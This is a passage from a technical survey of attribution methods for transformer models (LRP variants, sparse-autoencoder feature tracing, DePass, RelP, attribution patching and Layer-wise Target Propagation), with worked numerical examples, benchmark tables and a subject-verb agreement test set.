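The encoder's bias often acts as a threshold. In the two-neuron example, suppose w is (1, 1)/√2 and b is −2. The feature's activation is then 2.83 − 2 = 0.83, but tokens A and B still receive relevance of 0.71 and 2.12, and the bias receives −2. Removing token A lowers the feature by 0.71, as its relevance implies. Removing token B lowers it by only 0.83, because the feature cannot fall below zero.

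Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) used AttnLRP to trace SAE features to image patches in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. They trained an SAE on each layer of CLIP-ViT-L/14, an image transformer, using 500 million patches from ImageNet. Starting from one feature's activation at one position, they propagated relevance back through the SAE encoder and then the transformer to the input.

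Researchers usually label such features by looking at the patches where the activation is highest. This can be misleading because attention moves information between positions. One feature, labelled "despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but AttnLRP assigned the relevance to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The researchers say the feature needs both spilled pills and a frowning face.

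To test the scores, Han and colleagues started with a blank image, added patches from most to least relevant and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. AttnLRP did better than integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, and much better than ranking patches by the feature's activation at each one. The test suits the question because it measures the feature itself instead of the model's final answer.

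The researchers also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features that were active away from their cause were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, where they made up about 14%. The same problem should arise in language models, since their attention also mixes positions, but the experiment covered only images. Patch scores also can't show that a feature needs two things at once. The pills and the face can both score high, but the scores don't show that neither is enough alone.

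### Attributing a cosine similarity

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) traces whole subspaces to tokens using integrated gradients instead of LRP. Without using labels, the method rotates the residual stream and divides it into subspaces so that each activation lies close to its nearest neighbour within every subspace. After the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small, it found 11 subspaces with 32 to 128 dimensions each.

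They had causal evidence for some of these subspaces. In one test, they replaced the values in one subspace at a time with those from a text in which two names had swapped places. For the subspace that seemed to hold the previous token, the replacement changed the difference between two logits by 3.60, while the next largest effect was 0.03.

To interpret a subspace, the researchers looked for texts that produced similar vectors in it. They measured similarity by cosine, which compares the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. When the shared content lay far back in the text, they attributed the cosine to tokens. They scaled the token embeddings from one tenth to full size in ten steps, averaged the gradients of the cosine over the steps, and multiplied the average by the embeddings.

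A cosine is an awkward starting value for a propagation method. For example, the activation a = (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.89 with the query vector (1, 1). Gradient×Input gives the two neurons scores of −0.13 and 0.13, which sum to zero because scaling the activation doesn't change the cosine. If the query equals a, both scores are zero. Treating the length of a as fixed, as LRP does in normalisation, gives scores of 0.67 and 0.22, which add up to the cosine. Integrated gradients can avoid the zero scores because it also uses gradients at scaled-down embeddings.

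The cosine also leaves out anything the subspace represents by length. In one of the 11 subspaces, nearly all activations pointed in the same direction, so their cosines would be close to one, but their lengths mostly varied between 10 and 50 and reached about 2,000 at the end-of-sequence token. A pass that started from the squared length could show what made some of them longer.

Huang and Hahn kept the attention weights fixed while computing the gradients because they found the resulting scores more plausible. However, this hides tokens that determine where attention goes. For example, when a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends to the "B" after the first "A" and copies it. All three tokens matter, but the attribution would highlight only "B".

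This gap comes from the fixed attention weights, not from the starting value, so CP-LRP would have it too, and AttnLRP would only partly close it. Huang and Hahn also warn that the scores are usually too concentrated on the most recent token. They did not test the scores by removing tokens, so the evidence for the subspaces does not support the token scores.

### Stable scores in a clinical model

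*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) combined SAE features with token scores in a model that detects Alzheimer's disease. The model, ModernBERT, read text generated from patients' test results and other records, and distinguished patients from healthy controls with 72% accuracy. The researchers placed an SAE on its last layer and applied six attribution methods, including feature ablation, integrated gradients and Gradient×Input, but not LRP.

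To move from SAE features to the input, they give a chain rule:

Φₖ = Σᵢ ψᵢ · ∂zᵢ/∂xₖ

Here ψᵢ is the importance of feature i, zᵢ is its activation and xₖ is an entry of the input embedding. An LRP pass would divide each feature's importance by its activation and multiply the result by the input entry. Without these steps, the scores are sensitivities and do not add up to the starting value.

The missing division also gives features with large activations more relative weight than they have in LRP. Suppose one feature has activation 4 and relevance 4, and another has activation 1 and relevance 2. LRP multiplies their gradients by 1 and 2, but the chain rule as written multiplies them by 4 and 2.

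The researchers then trained another network to merge the six explanations into one. They measured relative input stability, which compares changes in the explanation with small changes in the input (lower is better). For patients, adding the SAE improved this network's score from 5.05 to 1.62. For Gradient×Input, it made almost no difference (5.61 and 5.63). The stability gain therefore depended heavily on the merging network, whose training objective included stability.

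Stability also doesn't show that the scores are right, since an explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable. To check whether the explanations made sense, Mamalakis and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5.1 the highest-scoring half of the tokens. It found more clinically sensible content with the SAE. Without the SAE, the explanations emphasised features of the task format, such as instruction counts. But if the classifier relied on those features, the explanation without the SAE would be more accurate. Removing the highlighted tokens would help show whether it did.

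### The relevance of a small reconstruction error

An SAE does not reproduce an activation exactly. *RAVEL* points out that the mapping to SAE features is reversible only if the reconstruction error is zero, whereas a rotation by an orthogonal matrix is reversible up to rounding. The virtual layer used by PRCA and DRSA is such a rotation, so it adds no reconstruction error beyond rounding.

Reconstruction error does not affect a pass that starts at an SAE feature and goes down through the encoder. It matters when the pass starts at the output and the SAE features are supposed to account for everything in a layer.

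A small error can carry a lot of relevance. Let a be (3, 1) again, with a context vector of (1, −0.5) and a total relevance of 2.5. Suppose the SAE reconstructs a as (2.7, 1.3), which leaves an error of (0.3, −0.3). The squared length of the error is 0.18, or 1.8% of the activation's squared length of 10. Its relevance is

0.3 × 1 + (−0.3) × (−0.5) = 0.45

or 18% of the total.

The error carries so much relevance because it points almost exactly in the direction to which the output is most sensitive. An error of about (0.19, 0.38) has nearly the same length but no relevance, so the size of the error does not determine how much relevance is missing. Real errors are often larger than in this example. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports that, in a set of public SAEs for the small language models Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, those that keep a fixed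 number of features left 6% to 17% of the variance unexplained.

### Ignoring, spreading or keeping the error

Suppose the reconstruction consists of two features. Feature 1 contributes (2, 2), which is exactly the component of a along (1, 1)/√2. The component of a along feature 2's direction is (1, −1), but the feature's encoder recovers only 70% of it, so feature 2 contributes (0.7, −0.7). The features have relevance 1.00 and 1.05, and the error has the remaining 0.45.

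| Treatment of the error | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Error | Token A | Token B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.00 | 1.05 | – | 1.825 | 0.225 | 2.05 |
| Spread it over the features | 1.22 | 1.28 | – | 2.226 | 0.274 | 2.50 |
| Keep it as a separate term | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 2.500 | 0 | 2.50 |

Ignoring the error loses 18% of the relevance and makes token B look like evidence for the output, although ordinary LRP gives it a score of zero. If the reconstruction replaces the activation while the model runs, the scores can add up correctly, but they explain the output of an altered model.

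Spreading the error in proportion to the features' relevance restores the total but not the token scores. It also raises the relevance of feature 1, which had no error. The method is unstable when the features' relevances nearly cancel. For example, if two features have relevance 5 and −4.9 and the error has relevance 0.4, spreading the error changes the features' scores to 25 and −24.5.

Keeping the error separate leaves the feature scores unchanged and shows how much the dictionary missed. The error's token scores are the ordinary LRP scores minus the scores that pass through the features. Here, the error scores are 0.675 for token A and −0.225 for token B. The backward pass produces these scores only if it treats the error as a function of the activation. If the code treats the error as a constant, its 0.45 units of relevance stay at the layer, as they would with a bias.

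A drawback of the separate error term is that it has no label and may mix several features. But a large error term is useful because it shows that the list of features leaves out much of the explanation.

### Sparse Readout Prism

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, report the error as a separate term when they explain logits. Their method, which they abbreviate to SRP, does not trace anything to input tokens. It trains an SAE on the model's output vectors, one for each vocabulary entry, and writes each vector as an average vector, a sum of features and a residual. The dot product with the model's final state then splits a logit into matching parts:

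logit = shared offset + feature contributions + residual contribution

The offset cancels in a difference between two logits. Given the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B assigned "bug" a logit 20.37 higher than "insect". The features accounted for 20.43 of this difference and the residual for −0.06. The most important features concerned software defects.

The residual is sometimes larger. Across 8,009 logit differences in six models, leaving it out gave a median error of 10.1% and reversed the sign in 7.4% of cases. The researchers counted a reconstruction as adequate if it had the right sign and an error below 50%. Between 72% and 81% of cases met this standard, depending on the model.

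They also replaced a model's output vectors with the reconstructed ones. In Gemma-4-E2B, the reconstruction captured most of the variance in these vectors, but the model's top prediction stayed the same in only 33% of cases. As in the two-neuron example, a short error vector can have a large effect. He and colleagues reduce such errors by also penalising mistakes in the top token's logit when training the SAE. A similar penalty on c·e, where e is the reconstruction error, would reduce the relevance that an activation SAE leaves out.

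LRP could also start from any feature's contribution, since each contribution is a fixed weight times the activation along one direction. A pass starting from the main software feature would show which words of the prompt supported the software meaning of "bug".

### How stable SAE attribution graphs are

An attribution graph links the SAE features in one layer to those in the next. Each link is a derivative that predicts how much a feature's encoder score would change if an earlier feature changed. Li tested these predictions on SAEs with a TopK rule, which keeps the k features with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The standard graph holds the set of selected features fixed.

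A small change can break this assumption. Suppose three features have scores of 1.00, 0.52 and 0.50, and the SAE keeps the highest two. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.03, the SAE keeps the third feature instead of the second. The second feature's activation falls from 0.52 to zero and the third's rises from zero to 0.50, but the graph predicts only a fall of 0.03 in the second.

Such switches were common. On five public pairs of SAEs from neighbouring layers, setting one feature to zero changed the selection in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in feature activations. Reducing a feature by only 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

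Li proposes the margin graph, which applies the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top k again. For zeroed features in layer 3 of Pythia-70M, this lowered the median error from 74% to 12% of the true change. The standard graph's error was only 7.5% in an SAE that kept every feature with a positive score. Activations change continuously under that rule, so much of the instability comes from TopK selection.

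The same limit applies to LRP through a TopK encoder. An LRP pass from a selected feature explains that feature's score, but not why it scored higher than the features just below the cutoff. AttnLRP has the same limit when applied to Mixtral's routing between experts.

Retraining the SAE also changes the graph. Li trained SAEs from different random starting points and tried to rebuild one run's graph from another's features. The reconstruction captured 85% of the graph's squared size using all of the other run's features, but 47% using only the selected ones. Adding back the tenth of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop, compared with 11% for a random tenth. This suggests that the links were fairly stable between runs, while the list of active features changed.

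The margin graph's better predictions of feature activations did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. In a test on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Li inserted the predicted activations into the model and kept the old reconstruction error. The mean error in the predicted change of the logit difference was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change.

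The reconstruction error explains this result. When one feature replaces another, the reconstruction jumps, but the model's real activation may hardly change, so the error must jump in the opposite direction. On the public TopK pairs, the jump from entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the real activation. Updating the features but keeping the old error leaves out the change in error that would have cancelled the excess.

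Repeating this step across layers made the predictions much worse. When Li converted predicted feature changes back into an activation at a middle layer and continued to the next layer, the error was 88% for the standard graph and almost 100% for the margin graph. When Li instead followed the change through both layers in the residual stream, the error was 5%. An LRP pass that crosses several layers should likewise stay in the residual stream and use an SAE only at the layer whose features it is meant to explain.

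## Forward decomposition and patching: DePass, RelP and LTP

LRP divides a number backwards from the output or from a hidden feature. The division can also run forwards. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, split each hidden state into parts and carry every part through the remaining layers:

xᵢ = Σₘ xᵢₘ

Here xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, and xᵢₘ is what part m contributes to it. The parts can be tokens, attention heads, MLP neurons or subspaces. To trace tokens, DePass treats each token's embedding as a separate part that is zero at every other position.

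### How DePass carries the parts

The model first runs normally. DePass records the scaling factor of each normalisation step, the attention weights and the activations of the MLP neurons, and holds all three constant. Each layer then takes three steps:

1. Normalisation multiplies every part at a position by the factor recorded for the whole vector.
2. Each attention head takes part m from the positions it reads, weights it by the recorded attention weights and multiplies it by the head's value and output matrices. The result joins part m at the reading position.
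3. Each MLP neuron divides its output among the parts. If neuron k has input weights fₖ, part m gets the share

αₘₖ = exp(fₖ·xₘ) / Σₙ exp(fₖ·xₙ)

After the last layer, the dot product of each part with a word's output vector gives that part's share of the logit.

The first two steps are linear, so they give the same scores in either direction. In the "Eiffel Tower" example, the part for "Eiffel" is 3 at its own position and, after the first layer, also 3 at "Tower". The last position receives 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.0 from this part and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from the part for "Tower". The backward pass gave the same scores with fixed attention weights. Outside the MLP blocks, DePass is therefore CP-LRP run forwards and, like CP-LRP, it gives tokens no credit for their effect on the attention weights.

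A backward pass suits questions about a single value, since one pass scores every token and component for the value it starts from. DePass runs forward and takes much longer because it has to carry a separate vector for each part at each position, but it gives the token shares of every hidden state and every possible next word.

### Exact sums, different answers

Hong and colleagues call the decomposition lossless because the parts always add up to the model's hidden state. But any split whose shares add up to one has this property, so it can't be used to show that the MLP step divides a neuron's output correctly.

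Suppose tokens A and B contribute 2 and −1 to a ReLU neuron's input, so its activation is 1, which adds 1 to the logit. The DePass paper compares three ways to divide such a neuron's output between the tokens.

| Split | Token A | Token B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the contributions | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Subtract the smallest contribution, then divide in proportion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Softmax (used by DePass) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
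| *Drop in the logit when the token is removed* | *1* | *−1* | |

All three sums are exact, but only the proportional split, which is LRP's basic rule, shows that B lowered the output. The softmax also gives a share to parts that contributed nothing, because exp(0) is 1. If one token contributes 3 to a neuron and 99 others contribute zero, the one token gets 17% of the neuron's output and the others share 83%. As written, the formula also includes later tokens, so unless the code masks them, they receive a share of an output they could not have affected.

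The shares also depend on how the input is divided. In one of the paper's examples, the three tokens of "Darrieux" score 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, which add up to 6.05. When DePass treats the name as one part from the start, the name scores 4.12. The total over the prompt is the same in both cases, apart from rounding. Under LRP's fixed rules, by contrast, a word's score is always the sum of its tokens' scores.

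In the paper's tests, the softmax nevertheless worked best. Hong and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on Known_1000, a set of factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by", and removed the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens from each prompt. The probability of the correct answer changed by 80.8% with the softmax, 64.8% with the second split and 59.4% with the proportional one. This is evidence that the softmax ranks the most important tokens well, but only weak evidence about whether the signs are right.

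### Tokens and subspaces in DePass

Removing the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered Llama-2-13B's performance more than removing those chosen by gradient or attention methods, both on Known_1000 and on prompts in which the model must name the recipient of an object. When the researchers kept only the top tokens, all methods did about equally well, with attention-based ones slightly ahead. The researchers chose the tests and the baselines, and had compared the MLP splits on one of the same datasets. The baselines did not include LRP.

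The subspace experiment is more relevant to partial relevance propagation because it starts from a hidden direction. Hong and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect untruthful statements from hidden states. The classifier's weights define a direction v, and DePass divides the activation along it among the tokens:

v·xᵢ = Σₘ v·xᵢₘ

The researchers then gave models a question together with a false statement. An existing method, TACS, removes the tokens whose own hidden states look untruthful. DePass traces these states back to the input tokens and removes the same number of tokens, choosing the ones that contributed most to them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of factual questions.

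| Model | CounterFact, no statement | CounterFact, false statement | CounterFact, TACS | CounterFact, DePass | TruthfulQA, TACS | TruthfulQA, DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 46.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.7 | 4.9 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 49.3 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 | 71.5 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.2 | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
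| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.0 | 3.5 | 17.8 | 43.3 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39.4 | 6.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

DePass did better for all six models on CounterFact and for the four Llama models on TruthfulQA, but worse for both Qwen models on TruthfulQA. Because both methods remove the same number of tokens, the CounterFact results are good evidence that tracing a hidden signal to its source works better than reading it off by position. They don't show that the tracing has to use the forward pass, because an LRP pass started from the same direction would also trace the signal to its source, and the paper doesn't include that comparison.

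DePass can trace SAE features in the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B, a feature for climate change had an activation of 7.5 at the word "environmental". The earlier word "climate" contributed 9.4 and "environmental" itself contributed −0.7. Han and colleagues had found image features that were active in a different place from their cause, and the same happens here in text, though the DePass paper gives only a few such examples.

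The last experiment splits the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 into a language subspace, defined by a classifier's weights, and everything perpendicular to it. When asked for a Dutch mathematician's native language, the model produced "Dutch" from the perpendicular part, whether the prompt was in English, French or German. The language part produced small words such as "the", "de" and "nicht". The two parts are not fully independent, because a softmax divides each neuron's output between them. Dividing the perpendicular part further would therefore also change the language part. The relevance split of PRCA and DRSA does not have this problem.

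### Activation patching and attribution patching

Neither an exact sum nor a plausible readout shows what a component does. Activation patching measures this by intervention. It runs the model on a second prompt, saves one component's activation, and inserts it into a run on the original prompt. The component's effect is the change in some measure L of the output:

effect = L(original run with n replaced by n′) − L(original run)

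where n is the component's original activation and n′ is its activation on the second prompt. Researchers average the effect over many pairs of prompts.

Each component needs its own run, which is slow for a large model. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all the effects at once with a linear approximation:

AtP = (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy applied it to the connections between components in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and reported that it found the parts of a model responsible for a task better than existing automated methods.

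Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep this formula but replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

RelP = (n′ − n) · ρ

The coefficient ρ is relevance divided by activation, so it is the context vector from PRCA. If the replacement n′ is zero, RelP equals the negative of the component's ordinary relevance. Comparing RelP with real patching therefore also tests the relevance scores from a truncated LRP pass.

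The normalisation example from the CP-LRP section shows where the two estimates differ. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, and L is its first entry divided by that length, 3/5 = 0.6.

| Replacement | True effect | AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| (−4, 3) | −1.40 | −0.80 | −1.40 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

RelP is exact when the replacement hidden state has the same norm as the original, however far apart the two are. It fails when only the norm changes, where AtP is correct. Swapping two names in a prompt probably changes the direction of the hidden states more than their norm, so RelP should work well on such tests.

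### How closely RelP matches patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used indirect object identification (IOI), a standard task. A typical prompt is "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", which a capable model continues with "Mary". The second prompt swaps the roles of the two names, and L is the difference between the names' logits. The table gives the Pearson correlation between estimated and true effects over 100 pairs of prompts.

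| Model | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | Attention outputs, RelP | MLP outputs, AtP | MLP outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
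| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

RelP came closer to real patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and mostly small for attention outputs. RelP did much worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, than on any of the others. The experiment can't show whether RelP gets worse as models grow or the problem is specific to this model, which matters because seven billion parameters is small by current standards.

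RelP used ordinary gradients inside attention, so the improvement did not come from the attention rules that separate CP-LRP from AttnLRP. For GPT-2 and Pythia, RelP changed only the normalisation steps and the activation functions. For Qwen2 and Gemma2, it also split relevance equally at the gates. This fits the 2022 experiments on CP-LRP, in which fixing the normalisation accounted for most of the gain.

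Conservation is the right aim for dividing up an output, but not necessarily for predicting the effect of a patch. Ordinary gradients may even be the better choice when a patch changes a product only slightly. Suppose the factors are 2 and 3. If a patch lowers both by 10%, the product falls by 1.14. The gradient predicts a fall of 1.2, and the equal split predicts only 0.6. If the patch sets both factors to zero, the product falls by 6, which the equal split predicts exactly, while the gradient predicts 12.

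A correlation also doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size, since it would be the same if every RelP estimate were twice the true effect. The scores stop at whole layer outputs and come from one templated task, so these results support truncated passes more than they support token scores, which require a pass through all the layers below.

In a second test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find the SAE features behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They kept only the highest-scoring features, replaced everything else with its average activation, and computed

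faithfulness = (L(kept features) − L(nothing kept)) / (L(full model) − L(nothing kept))

RelP did about as well as Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps for each explanation. About 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance, while 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. But removing the SAE's reconstruction errors from the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the features alone were not enough. The evaluation also left out roughly the first third of the network, where a backward pass has had the most layers to accumulate errors.

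*r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers*, a post on the Alignment Forum, addresses that problem by applying RelP's altered gradients to J-lens, which reads out hidden states using backpropagation from the final layer.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Dual Path Attribution* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) in the paper's current version. LTP sends a vector t backwards instead of relevance scores, starting with the output vector of the word to be explained. At each layer, it adds to t what comes back through the MLP block and then through the attention block. The score of any token or component is the dot product of its activation with t at that point, so t is again a context vector.

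In the gated MLP blocks of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, a neuron multiplies a value u by an activated gate g. If s is the gate before its activation function and λ is the dot product of the neuron's output weights with t, the neuron sends back

λ · (½ · g · w_up + ½ · (g/s) · u · w_gate)

The dot product of this vector with the block's normalised input is λ·g·u, the neuron's whole contribution. In attention, LTP gives a weight of one half to the path through the values and one quarter each to the queries and keys. It keeps the normalisation factor fixed and uses a linear approximation of the softmax.

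All of these choices match AttnLRP, and with the default weights the formulas are the same apart from the stabiliser ε. Jantsch and colleagues credit AttnLRP only for the softmax step. None of the paper's comparison tables includes an LRP method, so they can't show that LTP improves on LRP. They are best read as further tests of AttnLRP on newer models.

The disruption test deletes tokens, most relevant first, and plots the correct answer's probability. The recovery test restores the tokens in the same order. The total score is the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve, so higher is better. "Mean attention" ranks tokens by the average attention they receive from the last position.

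| Model and task | Random | Mean attention | Integrated Gradients | DePass | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Known 1000 | 8.6 | 19.2 | 14.6 | 16.3 | 28.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, Known 1000 | 7.5 | 19.1 | 13.7 | 18.7 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Known 1000 | 8.1 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Known 1000 | 9.8 | 21.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 31.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Known 1000 | 6.7 | 23.7 | 28.4 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
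| Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD v2 | 1.8 | 72.4 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD v2 | 1.3 | 27.9 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, SQuAD v2 | 1.1 | 79.9 | 8.6 | 52.5 | 81.9 |
| Mistral-7B, SQuAD v2 | 0.1 | 55.2 | 47.3 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IMDB | 1.5 | 11.5 | 11.1 | −15.8 | 30.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, IMDB | −1.2 | 31.9 | 15.9 | −12.1 | 26.3 |

LTP had the best score in nine of the eleven rows. On SQuAD, simple attention averages came close, presumably because the model mostly has to attend to the answer in the passage. The methods differed more clearly on the movie reviews, where DePass did worse than random, possibly because its softmax gives positive shares to words that count against the prediction.

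### A hidden comparison with CP-LRP

Jantsch and colleagues also varied the weights of the paths. One extreme puts all the weight on the paths through the attention values and the ungated half of each MLP neuron. This is CP-LRP as Achtibat and colleagues extended it to gated MLPs, so the sweep includes a comparison with CP-LRP, which the main tables lack. The sweep's scores are for Llama-3.1-8B.

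| What the backward pass holds constant | IMDB, tokens | IOI, heads and neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (LTP's default, equivalent to AttnLRP) | 38.3 | 87.7 |
| Attention weights | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| MLP gates | 26.2 | 45.0 |
| Both (equivalent to CP-LRP) | 27.4 | 30.0 |

These rows are comparable only with each other, because the previous table's Llama-3.1 figures come from an earlier version of the paper, where the default's IMDB score is lower. AttnLRP clearly outperforms CP-LRP on this model. Holding only the attention or only the gates constant loses at least 90% of the advantage on IMDB and at least 74% on IOI, whereas in the 2024 experiments on Llama 2, attention and gates each added about half.

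For components, unequal weights can work better than the default equal weights. Sending 90% of each MLP neuron's share through the gate raised the IOI score from 87.7 to 153.4. Jantsch and colleagues kept the equal weights in all their main tests, so they did not tune the method to its benchmarks.

### Components, patching and lost relevance

For attention heads and neurons, LTP beat attribution patching on both Known 1000 and IOI in all five models with gated MLPs. On GPT-2 Large, which has no gates, attribution patching won, with 142.0 against LTP's 112.3 on IOI. For the same model and task, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.006 between attribution patching and real patching for MLP outputs. The LTP comparison sets individual heads and neurons to zero in order of their scores, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues swap in whole layer outputs from a second prompt. A method's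 rank can evidently depend on the choice of test.

Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with real activation patching for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 IOI prompts. The Pearson correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among the heads with a real effect, the signs always agreed and the rank correlation was 0.905. Over all heads, the rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. A truncated pass can therefore identify the important heads on this task, but its ranking of the rest means little.

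However, most of the relevance does not reach the tokens. On 200 factual prompts, the total of the token scores differed from the logit by an average of 73% of the logit's value. The paper describes the loss of about 2.3% per layer as small, but it adds up to 74% over 32 layers. If the missing relevance is all loss, about 27% reaches the tokens, close to the 29% that AttnLRP kept in the vision transformers of the *HiLRP* study. LTP's token scores can still be used to rank the words of a prompt, but they can't be read as shares of the logit.

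## Testing token scores against a known answer: subject–verb agreement

A ranking of tokens is useful only if it puts the right words first, but for most texts nobody knows which words a model used. Subject–verb agreement partly solves this problem, because a present-tense English verb agrees in number with its subject. When a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", the reason should be the word "keys".

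Arras and colleagues built a benchmark on subject–verb agreement. They attribute the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms to the input tokens, then check whether the highest scores fall on the subject.

### Why the pass starts from a difference of logits

A single logit combines many reasons for a prediction. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Scores for "barking" alone usually highlight "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". Scores for why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" highlight "dog" instead, and scores for why it preferred "barking" to "walking" highlight "stop".

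The difference isolates one choice because anything that raises both logits equally cancels. If h is the model's final state and u is a word's output vector, then

logit(are) − logit(is) = h · (u_are − u_is)

An LRP pass is linear in the relevance it starts from, so the token scores for the difference are the scores for "are" minus the scores for "is". The numbers below are invented.

| Starting value | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | Sum |
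|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "are" | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Logit of "is" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Difference | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 4 |

For the logit of "are", "cabinet" has the highest score because a verb is likely after a complete noun phrase. But "cabinet" raises the logit of "is" even more, so its score for the difference ("are" minus "is") is negative. When this difference is 4, "are" is about 55 times as probable as "is". Adding the same constant to every logit would leave the difference and the probabilities unchanged, but it would change the total that an explanation of a single logit has to account for.

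Yin and Neubig used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to test contrastive scores, which explain the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. They measured the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the highest-scoring correct input token, here the subject. Contrast helped when a misleading noun separated the subject from the verb. In sentences such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the MRR of Gradient×Input on GPT-2 rose from 0.369 with a single logit to 0.631 with the difference, compared with 0.494 for random scores. Contrast did not help in sentences with a regular plural subject, which usually comes right before the verb, and the MRR fell from 0.944 to 0.889.

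The advantage may be limited to tasks with many possible outputs. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive and ordinary explanations of text classifiers on four datasets. The two kinds largely agreed with each other and matched human explanations equally well.

A contrast also needs a suitable alternative token, which agreement supplies automatically but ordinary errors often don't. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to explain why small Qwen3 models preferred a wrong token to a better one on four standard benchmarks. They required that substituting the better token put the model back on a correct path and that the two tokens' logits differ by more than 1. Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, met both conditions.

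### Building the dataset

Arras and colleagues started from 29,985 Wikipedia sentences that Goldberg released in 2019, drawing on an earlier collection by Linzen and colleagues. According to their description, each sentence has one to four "attractors", nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the attractor is "cabinet". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose the wrong form.

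The researchers identified the subject with spaCy, a language-processing library whose parser labels the grammatical relations between words. They removed three groups of sentences:

- 46 in which the singular and plural verb forms were identical
- 1,005 in which the parser did not find an ordinary subject for the verb
- 148 in which it did not recognise the verb as present tense

This left 28,786 sentences, 67% of them with a plural verb. A few more dropped out for each model, for example because its tokenizer split one of the verb forms into several tokens.

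| Model family | Sentences | Text the model sees | Mean length in tokens | Subject is a single token | Correct verb form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base, large) | 28,472 | Both sides of the verb | 30 | 96.7% | 96.9%, 97.4% |
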